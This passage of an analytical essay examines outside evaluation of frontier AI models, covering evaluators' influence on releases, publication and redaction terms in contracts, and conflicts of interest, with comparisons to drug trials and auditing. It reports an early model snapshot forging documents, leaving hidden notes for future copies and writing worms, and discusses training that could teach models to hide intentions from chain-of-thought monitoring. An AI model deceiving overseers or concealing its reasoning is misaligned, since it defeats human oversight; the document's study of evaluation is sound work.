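
Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often principals overrule their agents. They warn that the count will be too low if agents hold back proposals they expect to be overruled. No such count exists for AI evaluation, but enough is public about a few engagements to show what the evaluator's judgement changed.

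The clearest advice against a release came from Apollo Research in 2025. Anthropic had hired it to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo still wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the advice when Anthropic released Opus 4 that May.

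Apollo's judgement probably didn't decide what Anthropic did, although Anthropic literally followed the advice by releasing a later version of the model. Anthropic wrote that the findings largely mirrored what its own staff had seen in the same snapshot. It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a problem it had not yet fixed. In terms of the theory, the principal was already informed. A developer also rarely releases a snapshot that it is still training, with or without advice.

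Apollo had no say in the harder question of whether the final version was safe enough. Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the version it released. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, and believed that the final version behaved roughly like other AI models already in use. In an online discussion, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one participant found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such advice and then did not bring Apollo back for the final tests.

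Anthropic's explanation may well be right. Apollo told the AI model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most of its tests, and never used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and harmless assistant. But Anthropic itself diagnosed the problem and judged that it had fixed it. A second round of testing by Apollo would have checked both conclusions and shown whether Apollo withdrew its objection. Apollo's advice did remain relevant after the release. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report later that year, Anthropic allowed METR to talk to Apollo about the snapshot and shared evidence on the deceptive behaviour and the fixes.

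The gpt-oss review gave outsiders influence at an earlier point. OpenAI says the assessors' feedback changed the final version of its retraining experiment, which tested whether retraining could push the model to the "High" level of OpenAI's safety framework in areas such as biology or hacking. A better method could have changed the answer from "no" to "yes". The assessors therefore had some authority over the evidence for a release decision that nobody could reverse once the weights were public.

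How much this mattered to the release is less clear. OpenAI credits the assessors with changes to the experiment but doesn't say that they changed whether, when or in what form it released gpt-oss. It also declined some recommendations, but it published its reasons, so the assessors and everyone else could have seen if a reason was weak. Aghion and Tirole describe a comparable middle way, contingent delegation, in which an agent can go ahead without approval and the principal can reverse its choice only with great difficulty. The principal then steps in only when a lot is at stake. Having to publish reasons is a much smaller obstacle than the ones they had in mind, such as having to impeach a president, but it also discourages overruling.

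### Reviews after a release

Anthropic changed a good deal of text in its risk reports in response to METR's reviews. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic addressed many of these, and the final version of the review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

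In one exchange that went beyond wording, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not discouraged the AI model from writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought. If training penalises such reasoning, a model may learn to hide it, and an innocent-looking chain of thought becomes weak evidence. Anthropic at first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report. METR also noted that Anthropic had suggested steps towards avoiding such pressure in future models.

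In the theory, the agent has influence because it knows more than the principal. METR knew much less about Anthropic's training than Anthropic did, but it had influence because it asked about something Anthropic had not checked carefully. Anthropic then found the answer in its own records. A reviewer can evidently have some real authority without knowing more than the developer, provided the developer is willing to investigate.

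METR could not make Anthropic agree, however. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic said it largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern. It published the report without waiting for consensus, although it thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

The report on Claude Opus 4.6 went through a similar process. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues because of the revisions. One significant issue was that Anthropic had attributed the risk of misaligned goals mainly to reinforcement learning, when other stages of training could also produce them. In the other, METR wanted a clearer account of the abilities a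 model would need for sabotage, preferably with testable claims.

A shorter list of issues doesn't show that the risk fell, because a developer can resolve an objection either by adding evidence or by softening the sentence that drew it. METR's more practical recommendations would have required Anthropic to change how it worked. For instance, METR suggested that Anthropic monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, its coding tool, instead of 10%.

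METR also published a review of each version so that its first opinion would stay on record after the revisions. In a summary of the two reviews, METR (2026) asked readers to rely on its review of the draft it first received. If it had published only the second review, which was milder, readers might have concluded that the first draft was in good order.

METR was most critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research.

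METR objected to Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 employees in its survey thought the AI model met the threshold for concern, because one of them had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) dropped this factual objection and a minor issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report. The correction would not address most of METR's objections to the survey, such as its small size and leading title.

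None of these reviews could have changed the release of the models they covered, because the models were already public. Opus 4 had been out for months by the time METR reviewed the pilot report. Opus 4.6 had been out for weeks when METR finished its first review and for months when it finished the second. The reviews could still affect later releases by changing what Anthropic measures or how it trains its models, but nobody outside the company can easily tell whether they did.

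The contrast between text and releases fits another of Aghion and Tirole's ideas. A principal with many agents may want a reputation for overruling them only on matters important to it, so that they keep working hard. A developer that accepts most of a reviewer's corrections but keeps the release decision to itself is behaving this way. Accepting corrections also requires little sacrifice and makes the report more convincing, so the number of accepted corrections is a poor measure of a reviewer's influence over a release.

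The October 2026 agreement didn't obviously change this. The terms in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* cover what METR may see and publish. They should make METR better informed, which in theory brings real authority, and they put METR inside the company before a release instead of after it. But Anthropic's own staff are well informed about the same subjects. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would publish its own analysis, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's judgement on such a question can inform the public and put pressure on Anthropic, but a lack of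 knowledge is unlikely to make Anthropic defer to it.

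## Who decides what is published?

An evaluator with no say over a release can still put pressure on a developer by publishing its findings, but only if its contract allows it. Until 2026, the contract terms that became public mostly let the developer decide what was published.

### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts appear to come from more than one contract, since the evaluator is called the "Supplier" in some passages and the "Receiving Party" in another.

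The passage on research publications covers whatever the evaluator creates or discovers on the job, which the contract calls its work product. Either the evaluator retains the right to use this work for research and teaching, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right. An evaluator needs a licence only for something it doesn't own, so the wording fits contracts in which either the evaluator or OpenAI owns the work. In both cases, the evaluator can't use the work commercially, can't disclose confidential information without advance written permission, and can't publish anything until OpenAI has approved it in writing.

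The excerpt sets no limit on OpenAI's reasons for withholding approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but this describes its practice, much like the informal understanding METR relied on for its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. The approval requirement also weakens the evaluator's bargaining position. The tailored test suite in the earlier example was worth building because the evaluator had a guaranteed right to publish. A right that depends on the developer's approval is worth nothing if the two sides fall out.

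Developers have a fairly clear commercial reason to keep the outputs of unreleased models, and any work based on them, confidential. Rivals could use the outputs to learn before launch what a product will be able to do, and a large enough set could help them train a model to imitate it. But nearly everything an evaluator learns about a model comes from its outputs, so the evaluator's findings are also confidential until launch.

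After the launch, whether the evaluator needs permission to publish depends on which version it tested. The contract treats each version and snapshot separately, according to whether OpenAI has released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. Results from the released version are then no longer confidential on this ground, but those from an earlier snapshot or a version without safeguards still are. Under terms like these, SecureBio would have needed permission to publish what it found with the "railfree" version of Sol even after everyone could use the ordinary one.

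Another passage defines confidential information more broadly, as anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business or technology through the job, all of the work product, and the terms of the contract. The definition excludes information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it received from someone entitled to share it. The evaluator may use confidential information only to perform its services for OpenAI. Unless the licence for noncommercial research applied, an evaluator that invented a new kind of attack during the job would therefore need permission to use it for another client.

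In the passage about the "Receiving Party", confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Two years is a long time for AI evaluations because models change quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in less time than that. The passage also exempts noncommercial research based on the publicly available version of the technology, which gives the evaluator little more freedom than any other customer has. The evaluator may disclose information if a law or court order requires it, but it must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no similar exception for an evaluator that wants to warn the public or a regulator on its own initiative.

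OpenAI seems to have used these powers lightly in the cases that outsiders can check. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that its 2025 report on GPT-5 had to omit some details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions. But if OpenAI had blocked a report entirely, the confidentiality terms would probably have stopped the evaluator from saying so.

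### FrontierMath and the secrecy of the contract itself

Confidential terms can mislead readers even if the evaluator publishes all of its results, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and Epoch AI kept most of them private so that developers couldn't train models on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%.

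Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark in a revised version of its paper, around the time of the o3 launch. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until about then. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying for their work or who would have access to it. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

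Epoch then gave the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025). OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back as a check. Besiroglu also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But people reading about the o3 score in December could not weigh it properly, because most of them thought that no developer had seen the answers. An evaluator that must keep its contract confidential can't correct such an assumption, even if its figures are accurate.

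### Approval, redaction, comment and notice

People often describe all of a developer's rights over a report as "review". These rights differ a good deal in what happens if the two sides disagree:

| Developer's right | What the developer may do | If the evaluator disagrees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Stop the report | Nothing comes out | SecureBio's review of a chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report |
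| Redaction | Remove specified kinds of information | The rest comes out | METR's November 2026 assessments of Anthropic |
| Comment | Propose changes | The evaluator decides | OpenAI's suggestions on the tone and structure of the Hugging Face incident report |
| Notice | See the report before publication | The report comes out as planned | METR's report on four companies in early 2026 |

A developer may also want to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessments give developers time to fix what an assessor finds before the assessor publishes it. Computer security researchers usually give companies time as well, since an attacker could use a flaw published before it is fixed. A fixed delay does the public little harm, but a delay that lasts until the developer considers the problem fixed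 could work as a veto. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, therefore includes disclosure periods among its protocols.

The strength of a redaction right depends almost entirely on what the contract lets the developer remove. If the developer may remove confidential information, and the contract defines all of the evaluator's work as confidential, the developer can redact every page, which gives it the same control as a right to approve publication.

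### The dispute of October 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

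The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. Besides control over publication, the parties discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from embedding at two developers at once.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that the account didn't accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides had a working relationship. This distinction became the basis of Anthropic's three tiers of access. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators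 could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The more broadly OpenAI defines confidential information, the less reassuring its answer is. The excerpts from 2025 define it very broadly and also require written approval. Reuters had also seen a contract, from a developer it didn't name, that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly ask their contractors for such terms, but an outside evaluator's job is to inform people outside the company.

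Evaluators had little to bargain with except public opinion. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence committed developers to outside evaluation but didn't specify how it should work. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had given up any veto over METR's findings, and Reuters reported that METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

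OpenAI's agreements followed in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them from the evaluator's side. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI turned down.

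Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models. Appeals over particular passages would not remove this restriction. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI, will receive the complete findings, but the public won't, even though these may be the company's most capable models.

Apollo Research has slightly different terms, which thezvi quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

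OpenAI has a plausible reason for the attestation rule, because an employee may be mistaken or guessing about another team's work. But the rule makes it harder to report what an embedded evaluator is best placed to hear, such as an engineer's private doubts about a test. Employees may also be nervous about talking at all. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. According to thezvi, all three think the new arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

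Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain an evaluation's conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. This is an improvement on the 2025 excerpts, in which the contract's terms were themselves confidential. A reader who knows that OpenAI refused an attestation at least has a reason for suspicion, which Epoch's readers did not have in December 2024.

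### When the evidence is a trade secret

Developers have a serious argument for invoking trade secrets, because the same information can show that a model is risky and make it valuable. Some may also do so to hide embarrassing facts.

If an evaluator wants to show that a developer's models now do much of its research, the most convincing evidence would be a record of which experiments the models ran, how the company organised the work and how much time it saved. But a rival could use the same record to copy the company's methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive subjects, and adds that malicious actors could use some safety information.

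METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This justification isn't purely commercial, because people who worry about the pace of AI development also have reason to want such information kept private.

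METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they covered.

Readers can therefore see METR's verdict and roughly what was redacted, but they can't check how METR reasoned from the redacted evidence to the verdict. That check matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. A second group of experts might interpret the evidence differently if they were able to see it.

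The redactions didn't prevent METR from publishing a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same rights, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had held a right to approve the review, it could have kept that second finding from the public.

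Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody yet understands the risk of losing control of AI well enough for evaluators simply to certify that a company is safe. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views. Outside scientists could then help set standards. They could also tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one, which is nearly impossible if each publishes only a verdict.

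Cotra's other reason contradicts the trade-secret argument. Companies can rarely share details privately with competitors, for legal and social reasons, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents. These usually contain too little detail for another company to copy the methods. Cotra would therefore consider a report successful if it let a rival reproduce a company's monitoring system.

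The two positions are compatible for some kinds of information. If a rival learns how to monitor its AI agents, everyone is probably safer, but if it learns how to train a model at half the cost, the race speeds up. A contract could allow the company to redact information that would speed up the race but not information that would improve safety. Some cases would still be hard, because the records that show how a model came to misbehave also show how the company trained it. Cotra accepts that redactions for intellectual property make complete openness impossible. The Hugging Face report, for instance, included an appendix on its methods but not the investigators' prompts or code.

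OpenAI had redacted non-public information from that report too. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They made those changes voluntarily, partly because they didn't want to deter developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents.

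### METR's pilot with four companies

For its joint exercise in early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and a public one about all of them. Each company decided which non-public information about itself could go into the public report, but none had the right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before planned publication and told them this was notice, not a request for approval. It made minor corrections and added some information in response.

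The companies could have non-public information removed or reported without the name of the company it concerned. METR's public report opens with a redaction summary, in which METR states that, apart from cases noted in the text, it removed no information that was important to its conclusions.

METR applied this standard by its own judgement. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers therefore have to take a redaction summary on trust. It is still more credible than a developer's assurance that a redaction was harmless, because METR had read the missing material and had less reason to play it down.

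The weakest term was the companies' right to leave the pilot without public notice. METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### What readers can infer from silence

Under certain conditions, a seller who tries to hide poor quality by staying silent reveals it. Sanford Grossman showed this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Economists call the result unraveling.

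Suppose ten developers each have a test report that rates their model's danger from 1 (safest) to 10, with one model at each level. The public knows that every developer has a report and that nobody can forge one. If all ten keep quiet, the public assumes that each model has the average score, 5.5. The developers with scores of 1 to 5 then publish because it makes them look better.

The public now knows that the models without published reports score between 6 and 10, with an average of 8. The developers at 6 and 7 therefore publish too. That raises the average of the rest to 9, so the developer at 8 publishes, and then the developer at 9 publishes to avoid an assumed score of 9.5. Only the most dangerous model is left, and the public can infer its score from its developer's silence. If the argument held for AI, the public would learn every model's score even if developers kept all their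 approval rights.

The argument that sellers will voluntarily disclose even bad news fails if the public doesn't know whether a report exists. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a seller with bad news can then keep quiet and be mistaken for one with no news.

For example, suppose that half of all models undergo outside testing, and that 30% of models have a damaging flaw that testing would find, whether or not anyone tests them. Developers publish every clean report and suppress every damaging one. Out of 100 models:

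- 50 undergo testing. Of these, 35 turn out clean and their reports come out, while 15 have the flaw and their developers say nothing.
- 50 don't undergo testing. Of these, 15 have the flaw, and nobody says anything about any of them.

If evaluators announce each test when it starts, the public can see which 15 models were tested but have no report, and knows that all 15 have the flaw. If they don't, the public sees only 65 models without reports, of which 30, or about 46%, have the flaw. A developer that has learned that its model is dangerous therefore looks no worse than one that never commissioned a test. The secrecy also harms the 35 developers whose untested models are fine, because the public's estimate of the chance that each of these models has the flaw rises from 30% to 46%.

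If developers publish every test result that shows no flaw and withhold the rest, the chance that a model with no published result has the flaw is p / (1 − t(1 − p)), where t is the share of models tested and p is the share with the flaw. When p is 30%, that chance is 32% if a tenth of models are tested and 81% if nine-tenths are, so withholding a bad result protects a developer most when testing is rare.

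If a company can withdraw without public notice, the effect is the same as if a test were never announced. Readers can't tell whether a company missing from METR's report never took part or left after seeing its private draft. METR could remove this doubt by naming the participants at the start.

If the tests were announced, some companies would refuse to join. In the example, if only half as many models were tested, evaluators would still expose 7 or 8 flawed models instead of none. But the developers that refused might be the ones that expected bad results, in which case announced tests would expose fewer. Secret tests are also of some use, because the 15 developers with suppressed reports at least know about the flaw and can fix it. Silent exit was a reasonable way to get a first exercise started, but it makes less sense as a permanent rule.

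Trade secrets also weaken the inference that a silent seller has bad news. Robert Verrecchia found in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that a seller can stay silent without revealing bad news if publishing would be costly, for example by helping competitors. Readers then can't tell whether the seller is hiding a defect or protecting a secret.

A redaction, too, can hide either a trade secret or a damaging finding. Suppose that out of 100 evaluation reports, 40 lose a passage containing a real trade secret and 10 others lose a damaging finding that is falsely claimed to be one. A reader who sees a redaction would put the chance of a hidden finding at 10 in 50, or 20%, which is too low to accuse anyone of hiding one. If evaluators may say whether their conclusions depended on the missing passage, the reader can begin to separate the 10 from the 40. This right is therefore valuable for an evaluator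 to negotiate, even though using it reveals none of the underlying evidence.

Unraveling also requires an audience that assumes the worst when information is withheld, and real audiences are more trusting. Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, 2012) found that these films earned about 10 to 30% more in the United States than comparable films that critics had seen in advance. Anyone could see that the reviews were missing, but many filmgoers evidently didn't conclude that the film was bad.

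### Publication rights in drug trials

Nobody can count how often AI evaluation contracts contain an approval right, because most of the contracts are secret. Researchers have counted similar terms in drug trials. Ethics committees must approve a trial's protocol, which sets out how the trial will run and often who may publish the results.

*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) examined 44 protocols for company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. It found that 40 restricted the investigators' right to publish. In 22, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles that came out of the trials mentioned these restrictions. In 16 trials the company had access to the data as it accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for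 any reason. Protocols from 2004 contained similar restrictions on publication.

In a much larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (2016), Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues read 647 protocols for randomised trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement. The company had the right to review or reject manuscripts in 393 of them (86%), while only 39 agreements put no constraint on publication. The other 24 protocols referred to separate documents that the researchers couldn't obtain.

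The 86% includes companies that could only read and comment as well as those that could block publication, so it isn't comparable with the 22 out of 44 in Copenhagen. The figures on openness are easier to interpret. Among the trials with an agreement the researchers could read, 268 led to a published article, and 197 of those articles (74%) didn't mention the agreement. Twenty-five articles suggested that their authors had been free to publish, but in 18 of these cases the protocol had restricted them.

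The best-known AI evaluators disclose more than the drug researchers did. METR, Transluce and Apollo Research have all described the restrictions on their work with developers, and METR now puts a redaction summary at the top of its reports. These three are unusually open, though, and commercial evaluators may disclose less.

Neither study measured how often companies used their rights to block an article. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the trials that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration with those in the medical literature. The agency judged 38 of 74 trials to have positive results, and 37 of these appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared, and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the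 companies, the authors or the journals were responsible, so contracts may explain only part of the pattern.

They could find the missing trials only because a regulator had a list of all that took place. In July 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials that had not been registered before the first patient enrolled. The equivalent for AI would be announcing an evaluation when it starts. A 2007 US law went further and required many sponsors to report their results, normally within a year of finishing the trial.

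Registration shows which trials haven't reported their results, but many still go unreported. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the US law, in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The regulator could fine sponsors that missed the deadline, but had never done so at the time of the study.

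## Does it matter who pays and chooses the evaluator?

A right to publish does little good if the evaluator has reasons to be lenient with the developer. Developers choose most of their outside evaluators and give many of them fees or free computing. Nobody has measured how this affects findings about AI, but researchers who compared different arrangements in pollution auditing and bond rating found that reports were more favourable when the company under review paid the reviewer.

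### Who pays and who chooses

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, credits for using its models, or both. It says that payment never depends on the results and that some assessors decline it because of their organisation's philosophy. This rules out bonuses for favourable results, but an assessor may still expect a favourable report to lead to more work.

METR refuses money from developers, and also donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It says its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK institute, and that a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. Developers give it free computing, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that this free computing and its work on non-public models give it a reason to stay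 on good terms with the companies.

METR also said in the same disclosure that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI developers' staff, and that some people involved in the evaluation had close relationships with employees of AI companies. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

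Governments fund the US and UK testing bodies, so these bodies don't need developers' money. But they test models under voluntary agreements, so they still need the developer's consent.

Paying an evaluator and choosing one are separate powers. Donors fund METR's work inside Anthropic, for example, but Anthropic decided to let METR in. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about developers choosing their own reviewers. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which employees the team speaks to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

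### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

The most obvious conflict of interest involves Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for these evaluations. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

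Accenture also makes money from Claude. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic said tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, which made this its largest deployment. Accenture now offers clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity product it launched with Anthropic.

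If Faculty concluded that a new Claude model was too dangerous to release, or that banks shouldn't trust it with customer accounts, Accenture's consultants would have a weaker product to sell. Anthropic could also favour another consultancy in its sales partnerships without changing Faculty's fee. A promise that the fee doesn't depend on the results would not protect Accenture from either loss.

Accounting firms have had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the case as a warning about financial dependence. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. No such rule applies to AI evaluators. But the researchers' letter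 of September 2026 said an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a standard that Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a small nonprofit would struggle to match. Accenture also announced a similar sales partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so its consultants don't depend on Claude alone. The concern is about incentives, not anything Faculty has done. But NPR pointed out that neither company addressed the conflict in its press release about the evaluation work.

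Anthropic concedes that direct payment is a poor permanent arrangement. It said in the same announcement that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that neither source existed yet.

### The income an auditor could lose

A client's money can influence an auditor even if nobody mentions it. Linda DeAngelo explained why in *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation* (1981). An auditor must spend a lot to learn a new client's business. After that, it can do the work more cheaply than a newcomer, so it can charge more than its own costs without losing the client. The auditor loses this extra income if the client dismisses it.

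Suppose an audit costs the auditor 130 in the first year and 80 in each of the next five, and the auditor can charge 100 in each of those later years. It then makes 20 a year, or 100 altogether, and a harsh report puts that 100 at risk. Auditors competing for the client might charge only 30 for the first year, because they expect to recover the loss later. Regulators worried that such low opening fees made auditors less independent. DeAngelo replied that the auditor has already taken the loss when it writes its report, so only the future income can affect what it writes.

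An auditor also risks its other business if people find out that it was lenient. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, published the same year, DeAngelo argued that this makes large auditors more reliable. Suppose an auditor could lose a client worth 100 by being honest. If it is lenient, there is a 20% chance of exposure, which would cost it half of its future income from other clients. With 19 other clients worth 100 each, leniency costs it 190 on average, so it does better to be honest. With four other clients, leniency costs it only 40 on average, which is less than the 100 it could lose by being honest.

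A specialised AI evaluator that depends on fees resembles the smaller auditor, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and it therefore has few potential clients. Accenture resembles the larger auditor, though Andersen collapsed despite being one of the world's five largest accounting firms. METR has no fees at stake, but it could still lose access to the companies' models.

### Paying for what the client can count

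In DeAngelo's account, the auditor knows the truth and may hide it. A badly designed fee can also keep an evaluator from finding the truth. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) shows how much a client should pay for work that can be counted. Azoulay used the paper's theory to explain why drug companies keep some trials in-house.

Consider a red-teaming firm that divides its time between sending standard attacks, which the developer can count, and looking for new kinds of attack, which the developer can't measure. Let B₁ be the value to the developer of an extra hour of standard attacks, and B₂ the value of an extra hour spent looking for new ones. Let k be the searching time, in hours, that the firm gives up when it spends another hour on standard attacks. If the firm doesn't mind an uncertain income, the best bonus for an hour of standard attacks is:

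b = B₁ − kB₂

The bonus should equal the value of the countable work (B₁) minus the value of the other work it displaces (kB₂). If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 30 and k is 0.2, the best bonus is 4. If k is 0.5, the formula gives −5, so the developer should not reward standard attacks at all, even though it values them. The bonus should be even smaller if luck affects the count and the evaluator dislikes risk.

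The developer can pay a fixed fee with no bonus and ask for a sensible mix of both. That works if the testers will search for new attacks out of curiosity or professional pride, which people do up to a point. It works less well if the firm's managers want to save hours, as in the private prison example. Paying for each successful break isn't a full solution either, because testers may look for many easy breaks instead of one difficult one.

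### Shopping for a favourable verdict

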